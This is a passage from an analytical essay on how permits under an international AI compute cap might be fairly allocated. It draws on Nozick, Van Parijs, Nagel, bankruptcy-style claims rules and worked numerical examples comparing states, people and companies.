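In a footnote, Nozick allows that the egalitarian considerations he otherwise rejects may have a role when lawmakers have to settle details of a statute that no other consideration determines. The first allocation of a newly invented permit is arguably such a detail. His theory gives chip makers a strong claim to the $30,000 but settles very little about the other $50,000.

Followers of the nineteenth-century American economist Henry George would also separate the two amounts. According to *A Georgist Approach to Emissions Rights* (2024), people who work on a natural resource may keep the value their work adds but not the rent, which their work didn't create. This reasoning applies equally to the $50,000. The essay also contrasts natural resources with consumer goods such as beds, because manufacturers can make more beds when demand rises but nobody can make more land. Under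 a cap, nobody may supply more chips either, so chips become scarce in much the way that land is.

The essay argues that everyone has an equal claim to the rent because no person created the resource. But people did create the cap, so while Georgists can explain why chip makers shouldn't keep the rent, they need another reason for giving everyone else an equal share.

### Jobs as shared assets

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gives a reason for an equal claim that doesn't depend on nature. Rawls had suggested that people who surf all day off Malibu should support themselves and not expect public money. In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), Van Parijs replied that surfers too should get a basic income, a regular unconditional payment, because part of what workers earn comes from assets to which everyone has an equal claim.

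These assets include things people made. BIEN's *Philippe van Parijs, “Basic Income And Social Democracy”* quotes van Parijs's view that most income is "a gift from nature" combined with the capital, technology and institutions of the past, rather than the fruit of today's workers' efforts. He thinks all members of society are equally entitled to this gift.

Van Parijs's most surprising example is jobs. Employers often pay more than the wage at which everyone who wanted a job at that wage could find one, for instance to stop good workers from leaving. As a result, some people who would work at the going wage can't find a job, while those who have jobs earn more than employers would need to pay to fill them. He calls the difference an employment rent.

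Suppose ten people want eight jobs that pay $30,000. If the pay fell to $22,000, two of them would lose interest and the other eight would each have a job. Each job therefore carries a rent of $8,000, for a total of $64,000. Van Parijs would in effect give all ten people an equal claim to the jobs and let those who want to work buy out the others. A tax of $8,000 on each job and a payment of $6,400 to each person would have the same result. A worker ends up with $28,400 and a person without a job with $6,400. The difference is $22,000, the wage at which exactly eight people want to work.

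Van Parijs's argument depends on a job being worth more than the effort it takes and on luck helping to decide who gets one. It holds even though employers created these jobs and the shortage comes from the way they set wages. Compute permits fit this argument even better than jobs do, because their rent is a market price that anyone can look up, whereas economists have to estimate employment rents, and because a permit requires no work from its holder.

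David Piachaud, an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics, objects that Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who can't find work and people who don't want it. Those who choose not to work value their leisure at least as much as a low wage, according to a summary of the objection by BIEN, a network that promotes discussion of basic income. So a surfer who would turn down a job seems to lose nothing when somebody else takes it.

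The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar examines what he considers the most forceful version of the argument, a claim to equal resources. In *The Right to Exploit* (2009), he argues that such a claim can be parasitic. Suppose two people share an island with ten plots of land. One wants to farm eight and the other only two. If each gets five, the keen farmer has to rent three plots from the other. The landlord then benefits from the farmer's presence, but the farmer would be better off without the landlord.

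Applied to compute, the objection would be that most people would never have bought a data-centre chip. With equal permits, they could sell theirs to the few organisations that want chips, despite having had no plans to use a permit themselves.

But people who would never buy a chip still use services that run on chips. When the price of a chip rises from $30,000 to $80,000, a clinic that relies on an AI model will probably pay more for it, and so will its patients. They also have a stake in the cap itself, which exists because other people's chips might endanger them. The landlord in van Donselaar's example has no comparable interest in the three spare plots. These replies don't establish exactly equal shares, since some people use AI far more than others, but they do show that non-owners have interests of their own at stake when they claim a share.

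Van Donselaar's objection also applies to companies. If a company received free permits for chips it never intended to run and then sold the permits, it would profit from other people's demand in the same way. So the objection counts against free permits for established companies at least as much as against a payment to everyone.

Van Parijs's argument supports an equal income from the permits. It gives no reason for each person to hold a permit, and it doesn't require a separate fund for compute. He would pool the permit rent with the value of inheritances, jobs and land, so Caney's complaint about dividing one good in isolation doesn't apply to him.

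*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats Plan A's permits and dividend as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. A small group still owns the compute and robots, and other people share only the proceeds. The paper compares this with giving everyone an equal holding of capital. According to the paper, that policy would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate their holdings. Equal permits would have the same weakness if people could sell them permanently for a single payment of $250.

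### Force and justification

A cap also carries a threat, because governments would fine or shut down people who ran more chips than their permits allowed. Some philosophers think that claims to equality arise from this kind of force. For them, a shortage created by law is a better basis for such a claim than a natural one, because someone has to justify a rationing law, unlike a drought.

Michael Blake set out a version of this view in a 2001 article, *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy*. He starts from the liberal idea that people should be able to run their own lives. Coercion interferes with that, so a state must be able to give everyone it coerces a reason they could accept. Laws on property, contracts and taxes largely decide who gets what, and the poorest citizens can ask why the state enforces these laws when different ones would leave them with more. So a state should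 care about inequality among its citizens. Blake thinks it has no duty to make foreigners equal, because it doesn't impose its whole legal system on them, but it does have a duty to help them live decent, independent lives.

Thomas Nagel adds a condition in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). Citizens can demand a justification for arbitrary inequalities because the state not only forces them to obey but also claims to act in their name and expects them to accept its laws as their own. International bodies such as the World Trade Organization make bargains between governments and don't claim to act in the name of every individual, so Nagel thinks the demand for equality doesn't apply to them.

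Arash Abizadeh replied in 2007 that states coerce foreigners too, most obviously with border guards. If coercion calls for justification, foreigners are owed one too. David Miller later objected that keeping someone out of one country is prevention, not coercion, because the person is still free to go elsewhere. If every country enforced a world cap on compute, people would have nowhere else to go to run large numbers of chips, although they could still do almost anything else.

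Under an ordinary treaty, each government would enforce the cap at home. On Nagel's view, a Kenyan could then ask Kenya for a fair share of the Kenyan permits but could not ask the United States for a share of the American ones. His view has an awkward result if the United States and China impose the cap on countries that never signed, for example by withholding chips. People in those countries would have a weaker claim to equal treatment because nobody imposed the cap in their name. A. J. Julius made the general form of this objection in 2006, arguing that on Nagel's view a ruler could escape the demands of justice by not pretending to speak for his subjects.

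Blake's reasoning may support more than he concludes. He thinks citizens can demand equality because their state's laws determine who owns what. A world permit system would determine who owns one kind of asset everywhere. This could give people in different countries a claim to equal concern in how permits are allocated, even if they had no such claim about wages or housing.

How much that matters depends on how much compute affects people's lives. For most people today, a ban on keeping more than sixteen H100s would intrude much less than income tax does. If AI and robots did most of the world's work, as they do in Plan A by the 2030s, a cap would affect nearly everyone's income, and people would have much stronger grounds to demand an explanation.

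Owing people an explanation for the cap doesn't necessarily mean owing them an equal share of the permits. An Indian might accept fewer permits per person than an American if the alternative were no treaty and a greater danger to everyone. She would have less reason to accept them if the negotiators could have given India more without losing the treaty. So between countries, the argument from coercion supports a fair hearing, in which those who make the cap have to answer the people it binds. Within a country, it supports a stronger claim, because a government would need a good reason to give some citizens less of the permit income than others.

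### When all property is conventional

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), a book about tax, Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that people own whatever the whole legal system leaves them with, and that the system has to be just as a whole. Markets depend on governments, and governments depend on taxes, so nobody could have earned their pre-tax income in a world without tax. Murphy and Nagel therefore reject the common view that this income is naturally ours and that the government then takes part of it. Thinking that permits are less real than chips, because a legislature can quickly create or abolish them, relies on the same sort of contrast.

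On this view, a permit and a chip are both legal property, and it makes no moral difference that the law created the permit more recently. Even the chip's $30,000 price depends partly on rules, because chip designers rely on patents, whose term governments set at twenty years. A shorter term might make chips cheaper today but lead to fewer new designs later.

Critics in Locke's tradition reply that some property comes before the law. Someone who clears a field and builds a hut in a place without courts seems to have a claim to the hut, and a stranger who moves in wrongs them. The same could be true of a company that builds a chip. But a supporter of equal claims to the permits can accept this, because the law plainly creates ownership of permits, even if it merely recognises ownership of chips.

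Murphy and Nagel's argument therefore answers one objection to equal permits, that some people already own them, but it doesn't give a reason to divide them equally. If governments should judge the legal system as a whole, they might divide the permits equally, or sell them and spend the money on schools.

### Paying people to hold back

A rival claim is that the permits belong to whoever gives up building. In the example, each permit is worth $50,000 only because companies don't supply another 60 million chips. A country that would never have built any data centres has given up nothing and so did nothing to create the rent. Oil exporters argue similarly about production cuts, because those that leave oil in the ground raise the price for all of them. This claim explains where the $50,000 comes from, which a claim based on having made the chips does not.

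The obvious reply is that nobody was entitled to impose the danger. A driver who keeps to the speed limit makes the street safer, but pedestrians don't have to pay him for it. If running more than 40 million chips would put everyone at serious risk, companies that stop there are respecting other people's rights rather than doing them a favour.

Nozick gives this reply some support, though he opposed redistribution. He allows people to forbid activities that might harm them, but if the activity is an ordinary part of life, he thinks they should compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might never have had an accident. Those who forbid him to drive should make up for what he loses, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that isn't an ordinary part of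 life.

Compute has uses of both kinds. Training a superintelligence without knowing how to control it is much closer to the revolver, while running a hospital's appointment system is closer to driving. An aggregate cap restricts both, partly because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing. Companies with harmless plans would lose business for other people's safety and would have a reasonable claim to compensation.

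The size of that claim is hard to determine without an agreed measure of harm per FLOP. If only a few very capable systems are dangerous, most of the companies that gave up chips were not endangering anyone. The reply is strong against developers of the riskiest systems, but much weaker against a small company that rents out ordinary AI services.

A right to compensation also differs from a right to the whole rent. In the example, the permits are worth $2 trillion, and buyers who go without chips lose about $1.1 trillion. Compensating them in full would leave about $900 billion. But buyers who still get chips also lose, because each pays $50,000 more, for a total of $2 trillion. Compensating both groups in full would take about $3.1 trillion, which is more than the permits are worth because the cap leaves some buyers without chips as well as raising the price for the rest.

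Rewarding restraint would also encourage companies to exaggerate their plans. A company that expected permits for every chip it gave up would have a reason to announce enormous data centres just before the cap. Negotiators faced a milder form of this problem when they had to decide whether to count unfinished ships in 1922 and unfinished factories in 1987.

The largest builders also share this claim with others, because the permits' value depends on restraint by everyone who could build, including countries that would have become able to do so ten years later. If American companies stopped at the cap and Indian ones did not, the permits would soon lose their value. So restraint may justify some compensation, more for giving up harmless uses than dangerous ones, but it doesn't give today's largest builders a claim to all the permits.

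### Permits as government property

If neither the makers nor the builders own the permits, perhaps the issuing authority does. Burtraw and Sekar (2014), in *Two World Views on Carbon Revenues*, describe a similar choice for the atmosphere. If the government owns the atmosphere, money from emission permits is public revenue, and officials can decide where it does most good. If the people own it in common, the money compensates them as owners and should go to them as individual payments. Their shorter account in *Resources*, which has the same title, adds that in the second case a government that used the money for its own plans might in effect be confiscating property.

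Real programmes have mixed the two. In 2013, Burtraw told Resources that California was returning nearly half of that year's permit revenue to individuals as dividends, and that British Columbia was returning about 20% of its carbon tax revenue. He said an Australian scheme, then in doubt, would have returned about 70%.

Governments that keep the permit revenue can use it to cut other taxes. *Options for Returning the Value of CO2 Emissions Allowances to Households* (Burtraw and Parry, 2010) contrasts such a tax shift with equal payments to households. Taxes on work and investment discourage both, so lowering them reduces the programme's cost to the economy. Equal payments seem fairer and may be more popular, but they don't bring that saving. A government with revenue from compute permits would face the same choice.

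The government's claim to the permits looks stronger at first for compute than for carbon. Burtraw calls a carbon price the greatest creation of federally enforced property rights since the opening of the American West. He adds that the land already existed and Native Americans lived on it, just as the atmosphere already exists and everyone breathes it. A compute permit has no such preexisting resource behind it. Citizens can't say that the government is selling their air, so the permit may seem to belong entirely to the government that created it.

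The power to issue a permit doesn't include a right to its value. If it did, a government could ban bicycles, sell exemptions and be entitled to the money. People accept limits on what they may do because the limits protect them or others, and officials hold the power to set limits for that purpose. The same applies to a treaty. If writing the rule were enough, the United States and China could agree on a cap that bound the whole world and be entitled to all the money it raised.

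Charles Reich, a Yale law professor, worried about governments that treat what they hand out as their own. His *The New Property* (1964) compares government to "a gigantic syphon" that draws in revenue and power and pours out wealth as benefits, contracts, franchises and licences. People had come to depend on these things, and officials could attach conditions to them or take them away. Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, explains that Reich regarded them as rights, not government "largess", and wanted to limit how governments granted and withdrew them.

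The Supreme Court adopted part of this idea in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that a state could not cut off someone's welfare benefits without first giving them an in-person hearing. A court that treated compute permits the same way would not let officials cancel a company's permits because its chief executive had criticised the president.

Reich's view helps people who already hold government benefits or licences more than people who want them. The Cato Institute notes in its obituary of him that he thought current holders were presumptively entitled to keep what they had. His argument would help Microsoft keep its permits once it had them, but would give the teacher in Lagos no new claim to any. That is another reason to issue permits for limited periods, like radio licences.

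Hearings do limited good even for those who get them. *A New New Property* finds that the procedural rights Reich inspired have been largely ineffectual, especially for people on low incomes, and never gave them the security of landowners. A right to be heard by a compute authority might help poor countries no more. Several countries' orbital allotments deteriorated because their governments didn't answer a notice in time.

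The authority that issues the permits has to decide who gets them, but it can't settle this by claiming to own them. It can meet its duty to hear people and give reasons whether it chooses equal permits, equal payments or neither.

Burtraw does not endorse equal payments across borders. He told Resources that there is "strength to that logic", but that countries have different systems of property rights and many developing countries had not agreed to limit their own emissions. Without a shared legal framework, he thought it unreasonable to extend dividends from one country to the world. A compute treaty would supply much of that framework, so his objection would apply much less to a country that had signed the treaty and accepted a limit on its own compute.

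## What would equal treatment make equal, and for whom?

Countries that sign a compute treaty could all demand equal treatment and still disagree about what should be equal. If the permits are a resource to share out, equal treatment suggests everyone should receive the same amount. If the cap is a restriction that everyone accepts for the sake of safety, equal treatment could mean everyone should give up the same amount. These lead to different allocations because some countries plan to build far more than others.

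*Allocating the Costs of the Climate Crisis*, a law review article, separates climate proposals that divide emission rights per person from those that divide the cost of cutting emissions by ability to pay. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, reports that Henry Shue traces the question of justice to the international ceiling itself rather than to a natural resource. Once a ceiling is in place, one country can emit more only if another emits less. On Shue's account, carbon permits and compute permits raise the question of justice in the same way.

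### Dividing a chore

In 2002 the philosopher Martino Traxler proposed dividing the burden of preventing climate change as people might divide a chore. McFadden explains in *Collective Action and Climate Change*, an introduction for students, that Traxler contrasts this "fair" approach with a "just" one. A just division would be based on countries' past pollution, their gains from it, or their wealth. A fair division spreads the burden evenly from now on, regardless of the past. Traxler prefers the fair division because rich countries might abandon an agreement that based their share on what they had already done.

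Countries can share a burden evenly without each cutting the same number of tonnes of emissions. When two flatmates clean a kitchen, an hour of scrubbing is harder for the one with a bad back. Traxler would equalise marginal costs, so that the last bit of effort is equally hard for each party. He argues that no country would then have a stronger reason than any other to stop cooperating.

Gardiner doubts that this would hold an agreement together. If everyone is too strongly tempted to defect, it doesn't help that they are equally tempted. The outcome also depends on how one measures cost. Suppose rich people are so used to luxury that small losses hurt them badly, while poor people are already so badly off that losing more makes little difference. Equalising marginal welfare costs could then take more from the poor.

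Money doesn't work as a measure either if companies can trade compute permits. Each company would keep buying until one more permit was worth no more to it than the market price, so the marginal cost of the cap would be the same for all of them. This would happen whether governments first divided the permits equally or gave them all to one company. A regulator therefore can't use equal marginal costs in money to decide who should get the permits.

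Traxler measures burden by the kind of emissions people give up. Rich countries would have to give up all their luxury emissions before anyone gave up emissions needed for subsistence. Gardiner finds this laudable but points out that rich countries would have to take massive action before poor ones did anything. It is hard to see why rich countries would be more likely to stay in such an agreement than in one that counted their past emissions against them.

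### Four claims on a cap of 100

Economists study a similar problem in bankruptcy, where a firm can't pay all its creditors in full. They call it a claims problem. The game theorist Barry O'Neill gave the problem its modern form in 1982.

Suppose a treaty caps compute at 100 units a year, and four parties, A, B, C and D, would otherwise have used 120, 50, 20 and 10 units respectively. A has 3% of their combined population, B has 14%, C has 5%, and D, a poor bloc that negotiates as one state, has 78%.

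| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned use | 120 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Proportional | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Equal awards | 35 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Equal losses | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum share | 51 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Equal per state | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal per person | 3 | 14 | 5 | 78 |

Proportional division gives each party the same fraction of what it planned to use. The cap covers half of the 200 units planned in total, so each party gets half of its planned amount.

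The equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they planned to use. An even split would be 25 units each, but D planned to use only 10 and C only 20. A and B split the remaining 20 units equally, so they get 35 each.

Equal losses applies the same idea to the cuts. The cap removes 100 units, which would be 25 from each party, but D has only 10 to lose and C only 20. C and D lose everything, and A and B lose 35 each.

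Equal losses favour A because 35 units is 29% of A's plan but 70% of B's. A's share of the compute rises from 60% without the cap to 85% under equal losses. C and D lose fewer units than A only because they lose everything they planned to use.

A gets 35 units if the negotiators equalise what each party receives and 85 if they equalise what each gives up. Proportional division avoids this choice, since giving everyone half of their plan is the same as cutting everyone's plan by half. So whether a cap shares out a resource or a restriction matters a great deal, but only to someone who wants equal amounts rather than equal percentages.

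In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler described another rule that avoids the choice. They found it in the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law. In one passage, two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes the other half, so they split only the disputed half, and the first gets three quarters. Aumann and Maschler's general rule gives everyone equal awards, but stops each person's award at half their claim until everyone has reached half. It then divides the remaining losses equally.

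With a cap of 100, the Talmud rule gives the same result as proportional division, because the cap is half the total claims. With a cap of 60, A and B would get 22.5 each, C 10 and D 5. With a cap of 150, A would get 102.5 and B 32.5, but C and D would still get 10 and 5. If a cap rose every year, as Plan A's does, the largest builder could receive most of the growth.

*The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem* (Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella, 2018) compares seven rules for dividing a carbon budget among groups of countries, treating each group's forecast emissions as its claim. One of these rules, the minimum share in the table, first gives everyone the same basic amount, here the 10 units that D planned to use, and then divides the rest in proportion to the remaining claims. Duro and colleagues find that this rule and equal awards are the most sensitive to equity, and suggest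 that countries might accept the minimum share more readily. In an earlier paper, Giménez-Gómez and others preferred the Talmud rule.

All seven rules give equal amounts to parties with equal claims, including the equal-losses rule, which leaves D with nothing. Duro and colleagues favour less unequal outcomes when other things are equal, so their preference for equality comes from outside the theory of claims.

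### Should planned use count as a claim?

A creditor has a claim on a bankrupt firm because the firm owes it money. A expected to use 120 units of compute and the treaty prevented it, but nobody owes A those units.

Plans can still deserve some weight. If A had already built power stations and promised services to hospitals, a sudden cut would harm people who had relied on those services. Duro and colleagues argue that using plans as claims is also practical, because countries could negotiate without first agreeing whether population, wealth or past use should determine their shares.

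But D may plan to use only 10 units because it is poor. It has 26 times as many people as A but would have used a twelfth as much compute. If the treaty sets D's claim at 10 units, it bases D's entitlement on what D can afford. Under equal losses, D would then receive nothing.

Parties can also exaggerate their plans, which was a problem for the argument that permits should reward restraint. The rules differ in how much they reward exaggeration. If A claimed 240 units instead of 120, it would get the whole cap under equal losses and 75 under proportional division, but still only 35 under equal awards. Under equal awards, the smaller parties can gain by exaggerating instead. If C and D each claimed 25, all four would get 25.

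This year's division also affects next year's plans. *Allocating CO2 emissions* models this for the climate, where a country's emission allowance affects its national income and therefore how much it claims in the next period. Suppose each party plans to use twice as much compute next year as it receives this year, and the cap stays at 100. Under equal losses, A, B, C and D would then claim 170, 30, 0 and 0, and A would get the whole budget. Under equal awards, A, B and C would get about 27 each next year and D would get 20. Under proportional division, each party would get the same amount as this year. Equal losses would therefore turn an early lead into a monopoly, and A could then point to the other parties' small plans as evidence that they didn't need more.

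Claims need not rest on plans. *Fairness critically conditions the carbon budget allocation across countries* treats national climate pledges as claims on the carbon budget, but favours equal shares per person, adjusted for basic needs, past emissions and the benefits countries still get from those emissions.

A compute treaty could put basic needs first, much as Traxler puts subsistence before luxury. Suppose hospitals, schools and other basic services account for 30 of A's planned units, 20 of B's, 15 of C's and all 10 of D's. Meeting those needs would take 75 units. The other 25 would cover a fifth of the remaining plans, so A would get 48 units in total, B 26, C 16 and D 10. Deciding what counts as basic would be difficult. Gardiner recalls the first President Bush's remark in 1992 that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation". A could likewise insist that its people's AI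 assistants are a basic need.

People can also disagree about what the cap takes away. If it takes away the compute that someone would have used, A has the most to lose. If it takes away the legal freedom to run chips, the teacher in Lagos and Microsoft lose the same thing, and equal sacrifice would be a reason for equal permits.

### States and people

Equal shares depend on who counts as a claimant, but not on the claimants' plans. If each state gets 25 units, a person in A gets 26 times as much as a person in D. If each person gets the same, D receives 78 units, and if its plans don't change, it can sell 68 of them.

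Equal shares per state also depend on how many states there are. If D split into two states, each of the five states would get 20 units, and D's people would have 40 in total instead of 25. Governments would have to decide, for example, whether the European Union counts once or 27 times. The reserved orbital positions go to individual states, which favors small countries over large ones.

Counting people avoids this problem but requires choosing which year's population to count. A treaty that updated the shares every year might reward countries for letting their populations grow. Gardiner reports that Dale Jamieson would allocate emissions by population in 1990, while Peter Singer would use the forecast for 2050 so that countries with many young people don't lose out. For compute, using the United Nations' 2050 forecast instead of today's population would cut China's share from about 17%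 to 13%.

Even if a treaty allocated permits by population, governments would probably hold them. Gardiner notes that this weakens the case for the equal per-person scheme, because governments may have goals other than equality. A government that received permits on behalf of 50 million people could sell them and spend the money on its army. There are also rich people in poor countries and poor people in rich ones, so an equal division between countries can leave large inequalities within them.

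Any division by population would differ greatly from the current distribution. The World Bank's *Compute* (2025) reports that the United States has 4% of the world's people, 27% of its economic output and about half of the capacity of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list. High-income countries together have 97% of that capacity. The list leaves out many private AI data centres, so these figures are only a rough guide to who holds AI chips.

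### The United States and China

One reviewer of Plan A, writing in July 2026, expected the cap on robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and saw no obvious compromise between the United States and China. Allocating robots by population would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to allocating them by how many each country already had.

China had about two million industrial robots in 2024, roughly five times as many as the United States, and it has about four times as many people. It would therefore do slightly better if the treaty divided robots by existing holdings rather than by population. For compute, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* estimates that the United States had nearly five times as many H100-equivalents as China in October 2025. The United States would want to divide compute by existing holdings and robots by population, and China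 would want the opposite, so neither could get its preferred division of both by applying a single principle.

The reviewer may be too pessimistic about compute. Dividing compute by existing chips would give the United States almost five times China's share, while dividing it by population would give China four times the American share. Equal shares for the two powers would be roughly midway between these and easy to state, like the equal ceilings that Britain and the United States accepted in 1922. Plan A instead gives the United States 35% and China 20%. Equal shares for the two powers also wouldn't make treatment more equal for other countries.

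### Companies and their users

Few people defend giving every company an equal share. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi argue that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a smaller company such as Harvey AI. OpenAI would probably have to limit how many people it served.

They would give out free allowances of electric power for inference, using a formula from carbon markets:

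allowance = the company's computation × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power a company should need for each unit of computation, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies. Suppose the benchmark is 0.9, and two companies each perform 100 units of computation, with a factor of 1 for both. Both get an allowance of 90, even if one needs only 80 and the other needs 120. This treats the companies equally by holding them to the same standard of efficiency.

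Because a company's allowance grows with its computation, the total stays fixed only if the regulator lowers the benchmark as the industry expands. With a fixed total, growth at one company would leave less for the others, and the regulator would again have to decide whose growth to count.

Bornstein and Bedi's objection to equal allowances for companies doesn't apply to equal shares for people. OpenAI's size matters in their argument because of the people it serves, and under equal personal shares the company could buy permits from those people or from anyone else. Their separate reason for giving companies free allowances is that companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid paying. This is a serious problem for a national scheme, but much less serious for a cap that applies everywhere.

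### Two minutes each

*AI Cap-and-Trade* puts the largest training runs close to 10^27 FLOP. If a treaty allowed the world that much training in total and divided it equally among 8.2 billion people, each would get about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is too little to train a useful language model. One H100 running at full speed would use up that share in roughly two minutes.

A person can do much more with the same amount of compute by using a finished model than by training one. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a short question and answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters, or internal numbers. One person's share would therefore be enough for about 150 answers. For training, that share would be useful only if combined with other people's.

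Countries could pool their people's shares. Kenya's 57 million people would have about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Scher and colleagues think it took to train DeepSeek-R1. India would have about 1.8 × 10^26. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the shares of everyone in the world, so no country could do one alone. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the shares of 820 million people.

If large runs are more dangerous than many small ones, some supporters of a cap might welcome shares that people couldn't combine, because these would limit the size of each run as well as the total. If people could sell their shares, a rich company could buy enough for a very large run, so the treaty would also need a per-run threshold.

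A training run also differs from a cake because a developer can easily copy the finished model, so a single run could in principle serve everyone. A thousandth of the compute produces a complete but weaker model, not a thousandth of the best one. Running the model still takes compute for each user, and that compute is easy to divide.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three ways for countries to share the benefits of AI. They can share resources such as compute, provide access to finished systems, or distribute the money that AI earns. If people held equal training permits, they could share resources by pooling the permits for a joint training run, or get a share of the money by selling them. A treaty could also replace the permits with a right to use the resulting models.

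Even if these options are worth the same amount, they give people different things. Dennis and colleagues note that some countries want to share in AI's benefits so that they can shape the technology themselves. Access to a model trained in California wouldn't satisfy them, but a share of the compute, or a vote on how a joint training run used it, might. But sharing compute or powerful systems more widely could spread dangerous capabilities, which the cap is meant to prevent.

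Access may be more useful than permits to most people, but it requires electricity, an internet connection and a device. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones, for example by threatening to withdraw it. Money is easier to divide equally and leaves people free to decide what they need, but its value depends on the price of AI services. If a few companies bought all the permits and then charged high prices for their models, people could end up paying much of the money back.
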